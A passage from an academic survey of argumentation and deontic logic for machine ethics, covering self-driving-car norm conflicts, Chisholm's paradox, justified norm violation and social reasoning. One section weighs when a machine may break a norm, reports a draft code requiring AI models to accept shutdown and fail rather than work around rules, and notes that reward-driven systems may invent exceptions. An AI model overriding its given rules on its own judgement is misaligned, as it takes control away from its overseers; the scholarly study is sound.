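2. There is a risk of collision, and the car stops abruptly.
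3. There is a risk of collision and someone is close behind, and the car brakes carefully.

With no premises, the presumption is to drive on. If there is a risk of collision, only the last two cases apply, and the higher-ranked one supports an abrupt stop. If someone is also close behind, only careful braking is left. New information reverses the conclusion, even though no argument attacks another.

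The ranking of cases reflects values. In another of Verheij's examples, a driver can maximize speed or safety but not both. If the safe case ranks higher, driving presumptively implies maximizing safety. If the cases tie, each conclusion follows separately, but their conjunction does not, since no case contains both. This resembles the two preferred extensions in q3, so ties are a problem here too.

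Verheij's model accommodates numbers and degrees more easily, because a case can include the number of deaths or the time saved, and its author can rank it accordingly. But every case needs a place in the ranking, and the ranking does not show which value determined that place. A driver who asks why the car braked can learn that the case with braking ranked higher. A value-based framework could also show that safety outweighed speed, and which objections the car had accepted and overridden. The model also leaves out coordination between agents and critical questions.

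Value-based frameworks also fix the value of each argument in advance, so nobody can dispute it within the framework. An earlier paper by Verheij, *Arguments About Values* (2013), addresses this by translating such frameworks into DefLog, a logical language in which statements can support or attack other statements, including statements about support and attack. An audience's preference for one value then becomes a statement that attacks an attack, and people can dispute whether an action promotes a value. Verheij's example is the Dutch tax deduction for mortgage interest. One kind of liberal argues that the deduction demotes a free housing market, while another argues that it promotes low taxes for people with high incomes. The second liberal uses a preference for low taxes to attack the first one's objection. Someone still has to supply that preference as a premise.

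## Norms that conflict, give way or are justifiably broken

Hare thought that people should work through a hard moral question once and then keep the answer as a principle for similar cases. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, regard norms as stored answers of this kind. Norms save time, since a car that weighed mobility against safety at every lane marking would mostly reach conclusions already in traffic law. But a norm can be wrong for a case that its makers did not foresee. A machine that follows norms therefore has to deal with norms that do not apply, norms that conflict, and norms that it or someone else has broken.

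### From norms to arguments

In a structured framework such as ASPIC+, a norm is a defeasible rule. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, apply such rules to a self-driving car that comes upon a dog called Pongo. Three of their norms are:

- Dog(Pongo) ⇒ Life(Pongo): a dog counts as a living being.
- Life(Pongo) ⇒ O ¬Hurt(Pongo): the car must not hurt a living being.
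- O ¬Hurt(Pongo) ⇒ O HardBrake(car): if the car must not hurt Pongo, it must brake hard.

The first norm is constitutive, because it defines what counts as what, and the other two are regulative. Together with the fact that Pongo is a dog, the three norms form an argument that the car is obliged to brake hard. Every step is defeasible, so an opponent can rebut any step, for example by arguing that the car must not brake hard because doing so would endanger its passengers.

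Anyone who writes such a chain has to check whether each norm is triggered by a fact or by an obligation. In another of Yu and Lu's examples, Roger is the only passenger in a self-driving car and has to stay sober, as a driver would. Under one norm, an only passenger ought to be the driver: OnlyPassenger(Roger) ⇒ O Driver(Roger). Under the next, a driver ought to be sober: Driver(Roger) ⇒ O Sober(Roger). These norms do not connect, because Roger may be obliged to be the driver without being one. A constitutive norm, under which an only passenger counts as the driver, would connect the two.

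In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) name the two inferences involved. Both start from the rule that p makes q obligatory and conclude that q is obligatory. *Factual detachment* requires that p is true, while *deontic detachment* requires only that p is obligatory.

A norm may fail to guide what someone does for quite different reasons. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, formalize examples of each:

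- *Exception.* One ought not to eat with one's fingers, unless the meal is asparagus. A guest who eats asparagus by hand breaks no norm, because the norm does not cover asparagus.
- *Conflict.* In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro is prosecuting his father for murder. He ought to prosecute, he ought not to dishonour his father, and he cannot do both.
- *Violation.* A driver double-parks. The ban applies, nothing outweighs it, and the driver owes a fine.

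An argumentation framework can represent an exception to a norm as an undercutting argument, and a conflict between norms as a pair of arguments that rebut each other. A violation involves no attack, because "the driver ought not to double-park" and "the driver double-parks" are consistent. The driver's behaviour therefore does not defeat the argument for the obligation, which must still hold for a fine to be justified.

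### What someone owes after breaking a duty

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example that has troubled deontic logic ever since:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that he lets them know in advance if he goes.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only if Jones fails in his first duty. Traffic law contains many such obligations, such as the duty to stop after hitting a parked car, which the driver ought not to have hit in the first place.

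Standard deontic logic represents the statements as O go, O(go → tell), ¬go → O ¬tell and ¬go. The first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Together, these conclusions contradict the axiom that obligations never conflict.

Rewriting the conditionals does not help. If the second statement becomes go → O tell, to match the third, it follows from the fourth, because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its first part is false, and Jones does not go. So does any other claim about what he ought to do if he goes, including that he ought to burn down their house. If the third statement instead becomes O(¬go → ¬tell), to match the second, it follows from the first, because in this logic a duty to go implies a duty to make "if I do not go, then *x*" true for any *x*. The trouble comes from the usual interpretation of O,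 on which an act is obligatory if it happens in every ideal world. Jones goes in all the ideal worlds, so they cannot be used to work out what he ought to do if he stays at home.

An argumentation framework can contain arguments for both the duty to tell and the duty not to tell without contradiction. One argument derives the duty to tell from the duty to go, by deontic detachment. The other derives the duty not to tell from the fact that Jones stays at home, by factual detachment. The arguments rebut each other, which leaves two preferred extensions, and in one of them Jones ought to announce a visit he isn't making. Ruling out that extension requires a reason to prefer the second argument, such as that it starts from what Jones does, while the first starts only from what he should have done. Nothing attacks the duty to go, so it belongs to both extensions, and Jones still counts as having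 done wrong.

Gupta and colleagues use answer set programming instead. An answer set program consists of facts and rules, which determine one or more answer sets, each a consistent collection of conclusions. They translate an obligation into a constraint, which discards every answer set in which the obligatory act is missing. Because a constraint never adds anything to an answer set, the program cannot infer that people do whatever they ought to do. For Jones, the first constraint no longer applies if the program establishes that he does not go. One answer set then remains, in which he neither goes nor tells. If the program leaves open whether he goes, there are two answer sets, one in which he goes and tells and one in which he does neither.

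This is the right advice, but the program reaches it by dropping the duty to go. Gupta and colleagues handle the asparagus the same way, by having the ban on eating with fingers lapse when asparagus is served. The program therefore treats Jones, who did something wrong, the same as the guest, who did not. A longer version of the Jones program marks the obligation as lapsed, but the marker does not show whether it lapsed for a good reason or because Jones failed to meet it. If the programmer lists no condition under which an obligation lapses, breaking it can leave the program with no answer set. This happens when Jones stays at home and tells his neighbours that he is coming, because the third constraint discards the only candidate.

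Piazza and Sabatini come closer to keeping the broken duty. In their logic, each step of a derivation has a list of things that the premises must entail and a list of things that they must not. A derivation counts as a proof only if it passes these checks. In their version of Chisholm's example, a manager ought to review a budget, ought to submit it if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she does not. They require the obligations in a derivation to be consistent with the facts that it assumes. A derivation that assumes no facts proves that she ought to review the budget, and one that assumes she does not review it proves that she ought not to submit it. A derivation that combines these two obligations fails the check.

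For the double-parked driver, Piazza and Sabatini must leave that requirement out, because the fine depends on a ban that contradicts the facts and the requirement would block the derivation of the fine. Their logic can therefore express both a duty that still holds after it is violated and one that gives way to the facts, but whoever writes the norms has to choose between these for each norm. The logic does not yet rank norms by importance, which they leave to future work.

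### The heating and the window

A small puzzle shows how much depends on the way a system uses such a ranking. Three norms apply to a cold room:

- n1, the lowest: turn on the heating.
- n2, the middle one: keep the window shut.
- n3, the highest: if the heating is on, open the window.

They yield three arguments. H uses n1, and its conclusion is that the heating should be on. S uses n2, and its conclusion is that the window should be shut. W extends H with n3, and its conclusion is that the window should be open. S and W rebut each other, and nothing attacks H.

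*Last-link* comparison uses only the last norm in each argument. W ends with n3 and S with n2, so W is stronger, and the extension is {H, W}. *Weakest-link* comparison uses the lowest norm in each argument. This is n1 in W and n2 in S, so S is stronger, and the extension is {H, S}.

| Outcome | Norm broken | Comparison that yields it |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on, window open | n2 (middle) | last link |
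| Heating on, window shut | n3 (highest) | weakest link |
| Heating off, window shut | n1 (lowest) | neither |

The weakest-link answer breaks the most important norm and is also unstable. Once someone has turned on the heating, the argument for opening the window can start from that fact and no longer needs n1. It then contains only n3, so it defeats S under either comparison. A person who followed the weakest-link answer would turn on the heating, leave the window shut, and immediately have a duty to open it.

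The weakest link is a sensible measure for beliefs, since a conclusion is no more certain than the most doubtful step toward it. But a norm's rank measures its authority, and n3 has no less authority when a minor norm is the reason someone turned on the heating. Yu and Lu therefore use the last link by default and report that it is the usual choice for normative reasoning.

The last-link comparison has its own defect, because it lets the least important norm cause a breach of the middle one, although a person who left the heating off would comply with both of the higher norms. If the ranking says how bad it is to break each norm, the third row is the best outcome. Neither comparison can reach it, because no argument attacks H. The last-link comparison correctly settles the narrower question of which of two norms prevails when both already apply. To decide which norms to trigger, a system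 has to compare whole plans.

Many of a car's arguments also mix beliefs with norms. Suppose a blurred camera image suggests a police officer, and an officer's instruction outranks the lane marking. Last-link comparison then gives the instruction the same priority as if the officer were certainly there. A careful designer would use weakest-link comparison for the part of the argument that establishes the facts and last-link comparison for the part that applies norms.

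### A car, a dog and a tree

Yu and Lu's system, LeSAC, is meant to help the designers of self-driving cars show that a decision complies with the law. Each norm rests on a legal or ethical principle and takes its rank from that principle. LeSAC builds arguments as ASPIC+ does but allows only rebuttal. Its facts count as settled, so nobody can undermine them. Yu and Lu also reject undercutting, because an undercut succeeds whatever the ranking, which they consider groundless in law. Someone who thinks that a norm does not apply has to supply a higher-ranking norm with the opposite conclusion. This is a real loss, because an objection can defeat an inference to one conclusion without supporting the opposite one. At roadworks, for example, a yellow jacket does not show whether its wearer is a police officer.

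An argument can have several last norms, so LeSAC compares sets of principles. Under *elitist* comparison, a set is weaker if one of its members ranks below every member of the other set. Under *democratic* comparison, it is weaker if each of its members ranks below some member of the other. (The printed definition that applies these comparisons to arguments has the two sides reversed, but the worked cases need the order given here.) For the weakest link, the user compares all the principles in each argument instead of only the last ones. The two comparisons then give opposite results in the heating puzzle, where the sets are {n1, n3} for W and {n2} for S. Elitist comparison makes W weaker because n1 ranks below n2. Democratic comparison makes S weaker because n2 ranks below n3, so the window should be open after all. LeSAC's "weakest link" therefore compares the lowest-ranked principles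 of the two arguments only when the comparison is elitist.

In the case of the dog, the car is carrying Roger when it finds Pongo in the road. Braking hard would endanger Roger. The car could also swerve into a street lamp, which would damage the lamp, or into a tree, which by stipulation would damage the car and leave Roger unhurt. LeSAC reasons as follows:

1. Pongo is a living being, so the car must not hurt him, so it must brake hard. The last norm rests on the principle that an animal's life is worth more than property.
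2. Roger is a passenger and therefore counts as a citizen, so the car must keep him safe, so it must not brake hard. The last norm rests on the safety of citizens, which ranks highest. This argument defeats the first.
3. What is obligatory is permitted, so the car may refrain from braking hard. Since it still must not hurt Pongo, it must swerve.
4. One norm now tells the car to hit the tree and spare the lamp, and another tells it to hit the lamp and spare itself. Both rest on the same principle, so the ranking cannot decide.

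LeSAC lets the manufacturer state a preference to break the tie. Here the manufacturer prefers to hit the tree, because damage to public property causes it more trouble than damage to an insured car. Such preferences are used only when the principles do not resolve a conflict.

LeSAC then outputs an explanation that lists the norms it used, the two principles, and the priority of citizens' safety over the animal's life. The formal explanation does not include the manufacturer's preference, although that preference is the only reason the car hit the tree rather than the lamp. Yu and Lu think that a designer need not give detailed reasons for such a choice. But someone who asks why the car hit the tree should at least learn about the manufacturer's preference.

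In LeSAC, one broken duty would also make everything obligatory. One of its rules infers O *b* from O *a* and *a* → *b*. If *a* is obligatory and the car fails to do it, *a* is false, so classical logic makes *a* → *b* true for every *b*, and the rule then infers O *b*. Yu and Lu could avoid this by requiring *a* → *b* to be a logical truth.

### Breaking a norm to serve its purpose

In LeSAC, a norm gives way only to another norm or to a manufacturer's preference. Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents that can also break a norm when the values behind it require this, even if no other norm does.

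Designers of multi-agent systems often enforce a prohibition by removing the forbidden action from the model, so that no agent can perform it. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare this to putting up bollards to keep vehicles out of a park. Removing the action lets a designer prove that the unwanted situation never arises, but the proof covers only the situations in the model. If someone in the middle of the park has a heart attack, the bollards keep out the ambulance, and a norm meant to protect people in the park endangers one of them. Replacing the bollards with a rule and a penalty does not solve the problem, because the threat of punishment also discourages justified violations.

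Many towns give ambulance crews a key to the bollards, which works because someone foresaw that ambulances would need to get through. Bench-Capon and Modgil are concerned with open environments, where nobody can list in advance everyone who will need an exception.

Their main example is the British rule to drive on the left. It serves progress and safety, yet drivers cross to the right on almost every journey to get past parked cars and roadworks. Four digits describe the situation:

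- whether there is an obstacle (0 none, 1 slow, 2 stationary);
- whether there is an oncoming car (0 none, 1 able to stop safely, 2 unable to);
- whether one's own car can stop safely (0 yes, 1 no);
- whether there has been a collision (0 no).

In state 2100, the obstacle is stationary, another car is approaching, and both cars can stop. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions (J1 to J25).

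| One's own car | Oncoming car | Joint actions | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Anything | J1–J10 | Own progress and safety, because it hits the obstacle |
| Stops | Anything | J11–J15 | Own progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows down | J16, J17 | Progress and safety of both, in a head-on collision |
| Changes lane | Stops | J18 | The other driver's progress |
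| Changes lane | Changes lane | J19 | The other driver's progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | J20 | Possibly pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Anything | J21–J25 | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

The first fifteen joint actions comply with the rule, but each demotes at least one of the values the rule serves, which is a reason to consider breaking it. Changing lane works out well only in J18, which depends on the other driver, so the argument for pulling out is open to the objection that the other car may not stop. For an audience that ranks safety above progress, this objection defeats the argument, and the car should stop behind the obstacle. A driver who ranks progress higher will pull out and hope the other car stops. Bench-Capon and Modgil call that reckless and expect most people to obey the rule here.

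Without the oncoming car, the state is 2000, and only the five actions of one's own car matter. Continuing or slowing down still ends in a collision with the obstacle, and stopping still hinders progress. Mounting the pavement might injure someone, however unlikely it is that anyone is walking there. Changing lane demotes no value, so it is better than either obeying the rule or mounting the pavement. The method shows both that the car should break the rule and how it should do so.

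The second verdict does not depend on an ordering of values, because changing lane does not compromise any of them. This is partly due to the choice of values. Other road users rely on cars keeping to their side, so someone may think a breach does some harm even when nobody is in the way. A designer who agrees has to add this reliance to the list of values, and the ordering then matters again.

### Attacks on attacks

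A breach that people come to accept can become an exception to the norm. *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2019) proposes a way to record such exceptions without weakening the norm. An extended argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, a relation specifying which arguments attack which, and a second relation specifying which arguments attack which attacks. A set of arguments can defend a member Z against an attacker Y either by attacking Y, as in an ordinary framework, or by attacking Y's attack on Z.

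For the car behind the stopped van, take three arguments:

- C: the car should cross the marking, which promotes mobility.
- N: the marking forbids crossing.
- E: a stopped van blocks the lane and the road is clear.

N attacks C, and E attacks that attack. Nothing attacks N or E, so C, N and E are all acceptable together. If a lorry comes into view, a new argument attacks E. N's attack on C then succeeds, and the car has to wait.

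The undercutting argument about the police officer removed the argument for staying in the lane, whereas here N remains accepted. The marking still forbids crossing, but the prohibition does not count against the car. E permits crossing without requiring it, so an argument for waiting behind the van remains available, and the choice between the two depends on the car's values. To make crossing compulsory, E would also have to attack the argument for waiting. Bench-Capon and Modgil use this to answer an old question about what permissions add. If a system represents prohibitions by deleting actions, a permission seems to add nothing, because whatever remains is already allowed. In their framework, a permission cancels the effect of a prohibition that is still in force.

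Their worked example is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects citizens against unreasonable searches. Over several decades the Supreme Court developed an exception for cars, which they reconstruct in layers:

- The right to privacy attacks the argument for searching.
- The automobile exception attacks that attack, because a car may be gone before the police can get a warrant.
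- The possibility of getting a warrant in time attacks the automobile exception.
- Lowered expectations of privacy attack this last attack, because the police may stop and inspect any car on a public road.
- The car's presence on private land attacks the argument from lowered expectations.

In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the police had no time to get a warrant, so the automobile exception applied and the search was lawful. In *Chambers v. Maroney* (1970), the car was already at a police station and the police could have got a warrant, but the lowered expectation of privacy in a car defeated that objection to the exception, so the search was again lawful. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the suspect was in custody and the car was in his driveway. Because the car was on private land, the argument from lowered expectations is defeated. The possibility of a warrant then defeats the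 automobile exception, and the right to privacy defeats the argument for searching. The right itself remains throughout these calculations, which fits the way courts talk about it. If judges had written each exception into the right, they would have had to revise it with every new case.

### When to trust the machine's judgement

An agent that breaks a norm owes other people an explanation. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, base this explanation on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a speaker makes several claims at once, each of which a listener can challenge. A deviation from a norm involves an objective claim about the facts, a subjective claim about the agent's own attitude, and a practical claim that the deviation is right in the circumstances. If the car crosses the marking, someone can ask whether the road was clear, whether the car really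 crossed for the reason it gives, and whether that reason was good enough. Bench-Capon and Modgil's arguments address the facts and the quality of the reason, but do not establish that the reason was sincere.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in September 2026 in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

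This policy differs from putting up bollards because the model may well be able to get around the rule but does not. A person who learns of the failure can then change the rule or allow a justified exception, a decision the policy leaves to humans.

The disagreement depends largely on how often a machine is right when it concludes that it should break a norm. Call this probability *p*. Let *b* be the gain from a justified violation compared with obeying, and *c* the loss from an unjustified one. Breaking the norm is better on average if *p* · *b* > (1 − *p*) · *c*, or equivalently if *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*). At the park, *b* is a life and *c* may be only some damaged grass, so even a fairly unreliable machine should let the ambulance in. With an oncoming car, *b* is a minute saved and *c* is a head-on collision, so the driver has to be almost certain.

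Bench-Capon and Modgil say that norms serve well most of the time. Justified violations must then be rare, which makes a high *p* difficult to achieve. Suppose that one situation in a thousand calls for a violation and that the machine always recognizes it, but also misjudges 1% of the other situations. It would then judge a violation justified about eleven times in a thousand and be right only once. Microsoft's rule makes good sense for such a machine.

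Bench-Capon and Modgil's approach also requires the machine to have an acceptable ordering of values. They suggest deriving one from court decisions, or from fables and parables written to teach one. They advise against extracting norms from large sets of cases, because the authority of such norms rests on the number of supporting cases, and justified violations are rare. A system that learns from rewards may make a different mistake, finding an exception whenever a norm keeps it from its reward.

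Microsoft's rule also has assumptions, which are that failing is safe and that a person can step in before the failure does much harm. In states 2000 and 2100, failing means the car stops behind the obstacle, which only delays it. But if the third digit is 1, the car cannot stop safely. If the other lane is empty, it can obey the traffic rule and crash, risk hitting pedestrians, or break the traffic rule by crossing the line and hurt nobody. It also has no time to ask anyone, whereas a program that edits files can usually wait for an answer. A designer could therefore let a car cross the line to avoid a crash but require the program to stop and ask, even if both were equally good at judging when a norm should give way.

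## Reasoning about what others will do and what they owe

A car that pulls out to pass an obstacle may need an oncoming driver to stop. Predicting whether the driver will stop is different from deciding whether he ought to, but both are called social reasoning. The term also covers working out what one should do because of someone else's duty, and judging what someone else has done.

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these four. A care robot on a hospital ward has read in a patient's chart that the nurse must give him a drug at eight o'clock. It is now five past eight, the nurse is writing up her notes, and the robot believes she has forgotten.

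| Kind of reasoning | The robot's question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Will she give the drug if nobody reminds her? | Her memory, habits and workload |
| Ascription | Does she have to give it? | The doctor's order and the ward's rules |
| Derivation | What must the robot do, given her duty? | Norms that apply to the robot |
| Judgement | If she never gives it, has she acted wrongly? | Her duty, what she knew and her reasons |

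What the nurse will do can differ from what she is obliged to do. She may be certain to neglect a duty, or she may be about to give a drug that the doctor has cancelled.

### Whether others will play their part

Suppose the robot considers waiting. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's transition systems, an argument for waiting is an argument for the joint action in which the robot waits and the nurse gives the drug. Critical question 17 covers the objection that she may not give the drug. The original method allows two replies. The robot can argue that the outcome would be acceptable even then, which it can check against its own values. Or it can argue that the nurse will give the drug, and to defend this it has to assume what she believes, which values she recognizes and how she ranks them.

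Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* (2016) that such assumptions are hard to justify. They report that agents which expect others to be like themselves tend to perform badly, and that assuming everyone simply wants more money works no better. A respondent in the Ultimatum Game who cared only about money would accept any offer, but in the experiments they cite, the Hadza rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer, although more than three quarters of their offers were below 30%. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea even rejected offers of more than half.

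Their solution is to argue for the agent's own action and to consider every joint action that could result from it. The agent gives each value a numerical weight, which also supplies the degrees that a bare ordering of values lacks. The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of what it promotes minus what it demotes. If *p* is the probability that the others act as the agent hopes, the expected utility of an action is:

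*p* × (utility of the hoped-for outcome) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of the worst outcome)

They illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player can always guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, so gains and losses are measured relative to 1. In the table, the first letter is the player's own choice (C for cooperate, D for defect) and the second is the other player's.

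| Choices | Payoffs | Own money only | Other's money at half weight | Guilt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a player who values only their own money, cooperating is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 and defecting is worth 4*p*. Defecting is better for every *p*, so it is the dominant action. If the other player's money counts half as much as one's own, cooperating is worth 1 + 2*p* and defecting 3.5*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is below 2/3. If the player also feels guilty about defecting against someone who cooperates, and the guilt counts as much as losing one unit of money, defecting is worth only 2.5*p* and cooperating is dominant.

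If a player gives the other player's payoff half the weight of their own, cooperation is the better choice when the other player will probably defect. A player who cooperates with a defector loses one unit and gives the other player four, which count as two at half weight. A player who defects against a cooperator gains two units, while the other player loses three, which count as one and a half. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that a parent might well put a child's needs first in this way, but that most players would want to avoid cooperating with someone who defects.

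Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*, turn these calculations into three argument schemes, which an adviser could use to recommend an action:

- *Argument from dominance*: with your values and weights, this action is at least as good as any other, whatever the probability that the others comply.
- *Argument from positive expected utility*: this action never has a negative expected utility, so you lose nothing by it, although another action might be better.
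- *Argument from probable compliance*: this action is better as long as the probability is above (or below) a certain crossover point.

An opponent can ask whether each listed value is relevant, whether any are missing, and whether the weights are right. Against an argument from probable compliance, the opponent can also ask whether the probability is on the right side of the crossover. In a sample dialogue, one speaker recommends defection based on money alone. The second speaker replies that the other player's payoff should count at half weight, which makes cooperation better when the probability that the other player cooperates is below 2/3. The first speaker then proposes a weight of 0.25, which makes defection dominant again.

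In general, if the other player's money has weight *w*, cooperating is better when *p* < (4*w* − 1) / (1 + *w*). Defection is dominant up to a weight of 1/4, and cooperation is dominant from 2/3 upwards. People who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on what to do if their weights fall in the same range.

Between those two weights, the choice depends on *p*, so the player does need to know something about the other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that reasons for expecting cooperation, such as the other player being a relative, are often also reasons for giving that player's money more weight. Some of the values they use also involve assumptions about other people. In the Ultimatum Game, one value is the respondent's contentment, which a low offer demotes, but whether a low offer annoys someone varies between societies. The schemes still avoid having to reconstruct the other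 agent's whole deliberation.

The method also works with many agents, because only the outcomes matter, not who brings them about. If five respondents vote independently and each has a one in six chance of rejecting a fair offer, a majority accepts about 96% of the time, but all five accept only about 40% of the time. With more than two outcomes, however, calculating an action's value from the worst one can mislead. Suppose an action has an even chance of achieving its hoped-for outcome, worth 10, and its worst outcome is worth −10. Its calculated value is 0, so a safe action worth 3 looks better. But if the likely alternative to the hoped-for outcome is worth 5, the risky action is worth 7.5.

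To evaluate their model, Atkinson and Bench-Capon tried to reproduce differences between small-scale societies in the Ultimatum Game. An equal offer is dominant under a profile that gives generosity a weight of 1 and one's own money 0.3, and also under one that replaces generosity with the respondent's contentment. They associate these profiles with societies whose members work together or trade a great deal, where the highest average offers were 58% and 51%. A profile with only one's own money makes a low offer dominant, and the lowest average offer, 26%, came from groups that cooperated and traded little. They call these results preliminary. Because they chose the weights with knowledge of the experiments and left the respondents' behaviour for later work, the results show that the model can represent such differences but not that it can predict them.

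Suppose a missed dose has a utility of −10, an interruption has a utility of −1, and a reminder always works. If *p* is the robot's probability that the nurse will remember, waiting has an expected utility of −10(1 − *p*) and reminding has a utility of −1. The robot should therefore remind her unless it is more than 90% sure that she will remember. It can calculate this without knowing her values, but the calculation also leaves out her duty. It would be the same if the drug came from an automatic pump that sometimes jams.

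### Ascribing a duty to someone else

To represent the nurse's duty, the robot needs a language in which a statement about what one agent must do can be part of what another agent believes. The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues have developed such languages, which they call cognitive calculi. In the version that Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, present, there are operators for perceiving, knowing, believing, saying, desiring, intending and being obliged. B(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* believes φ at time *t*. O(*a*, *t*, φ, *x*) means that at time *t*, agent *a* ought to do *x* if φ holds. The operators can be nested:

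- O(nurse, *t*, due, give): if the dose is due, the nurse ought to give it.
- B(robot, *t*, O(nurse, *t*, due, give)): the robot believes that she has this duty.
- B(robot, *t*, ¬B(nurse, *t*, due)): the robot believes that she does not realize the dose is due.

Any of these can be true without the others, so the robot can be wrong about her duty, and she can have a duty she is not thinking about.

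One inference rule connects duty with intention. If an agent believes φ, believes it ought to do *x* if φ holds, and does have this duty, then the agent knows that it intends to do *x*. If the nurse does not intend to give the drug, the robot can conclude that at least one condition is false: she does not think the dose is due, she does not think giving it is her job, or giving it is not her job.

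The rule leaves out a fourth possibility, that she knows her duty and ignores it. Under another rule of the calculus, an agent that intends an act perceives it happening. An agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true. Together, these rules imply that anyone who correctly believes that they have a duty, and that its condition holds, carries it out. Bringsjord and Giancola also define *akrasia*, or weakness of will, in which an agent gives in to a desire although it believes it ought to do something else. Taken literally, their rules allow this only if the agent is mistaken about its duty or does not believe that the condition holds. This is a sensible specification for a robot, but it does not describe nurses accurately, because they sometimes knowingly neglect their duties.

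Forgetting is a problem too. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) uses a simpler calculus in which an agent believes φ now if propositions it believed at earlier times together prove φ. Under this rule, agents never forget. If the robot saw the nurse read the chart at seven, it has to conclude that at five past eight she still believes the drug was due at eight. A designer who wants the robot to notice when people forget has to make the rule defeasible.

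The 2021 paper mainly aims to deal with agents that receive conflicting reports. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* gives an example in which Alice reports a blue cube on a table and Bob, standing beside her, reports an orange sphere. Deduction alone can show that they disagree, but not whom to believe.

In the 2021 scenario, a military squad suspects that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack, but civilians may be inside. An adjudicator, a program that collects reports from other machines, must decide whether destroying the building would be permissible under the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine sets conditions for acts that have both good and bad effects. The only condition in dispute is that the good must sufficiently outweigh the bad, which here requires that the people inside are planning an attack and that none of them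 is a civilian.

The adjudicator ranks its beliefs by strength:

- Level 1: at least one other agent believes the proposition.
- Level 2: in addition, believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgement.
- Level 3: in addition, believing it is more reasonable than believing the opposite.
- Level 4: every agent believes it.

One attitude is more reasonable than another if more agents hold it. The reports then arrive one after another, and the last column shows how strongly the adjudicator believes that the condition is *not* met.

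| Report | Counts as | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | Condition not met | 3 |
| A low-altitude drone malfunctions and reports that someone is both inside and not inside | Withholding judgement | 2 |
| Radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Condition met | 1 |
| The low-altitude drone, now repaired, sees two civilians with a car engine | Condition not met | 3 |

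The adjudicator concludes that the squad may not destroy the building. Bringsjord and colleagues implemented part of this reasoning in their theorem prover, which took about three to four seconds for each report.

The levels let the adjudicator lose and regain confidence, and act on contradictory reports without deriving everything from the contradiction. The definitions need some repair, though. After the malfunction, one agent believes that the condition is not met, one withholds judgement and none believes that it is met. The definitions then give level 3 if a tie is enough and level 1 if it is not, but never level 2.

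Counting agents is also a crude way to weigh evidence. The final verdict relies on two contradictory reports, one from a drone that found nobody inside and one from a drone that found two civilians. If the adjudicator dropped the first report once other devices had detected people, it would have one agent on each side, and its belief would reach level 3 only if a tie is enough. The paper says that an adjudicator should consider the strength of each agent's argument, but these levels do not measure that strength. An appendix describes a richer calculus with finer levels, in which a conclusion is only as strong as the weakest belief it depends on.

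Counting the people on each side works even less well for disputes about duties than for disputes about facts. If three colleagues tell the robot that the nurse must give the drug, and the doctor says that she has cancelled the order, the doctor is outnumbered, but her decision settles what the nurse has to do. A robot that resolves disputes about duties must therefore know who has the authority to create and cancel those duties.

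### Duties that depend on other people's duties

The nurse's duty does not by itself oblige the robot to do anything. From the premises that she must give the drug and has not given it, deontic logic does not derive that the robot must remind her. That takes a further norm. With defeasible rules, a ward might have these:

- s1: order ⇒ the nurse must give the drug
- s2: the nurse must give the drug, and she is late ⇒ the robot must remind her
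- s3: the nurse had to give the drug, and she never did ⇒ the manager must sanction her
- s4: the manager had to sanction her, and did not ⇒ the director must sanction the manager

Rules s3 and s4 are second-order duties because they apply when someone else has failed in a duty. A norm like s4, which requires people to sanction those who fail to sanction others, is a metanorm.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a group might want to fine defectors. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, a player who cares only about their own money gains 4*p* − (3*p* − 1) = *p* + 1 by defecting rather than cooperating. This is never more than 2, so a fine of more than 2 makes cooperation dominant. But somebody has to impose the fine, and a selfish observer will not impose it if doing so takes time or loses them goodwill. If an observer loses *e* by imposing the fine and has a probability *q*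 of receiving a penalty *g* for not imposing it, they do better to impose it when *qg* > *e*. Somebody then has to impose that penalty, which raises the same problem again.

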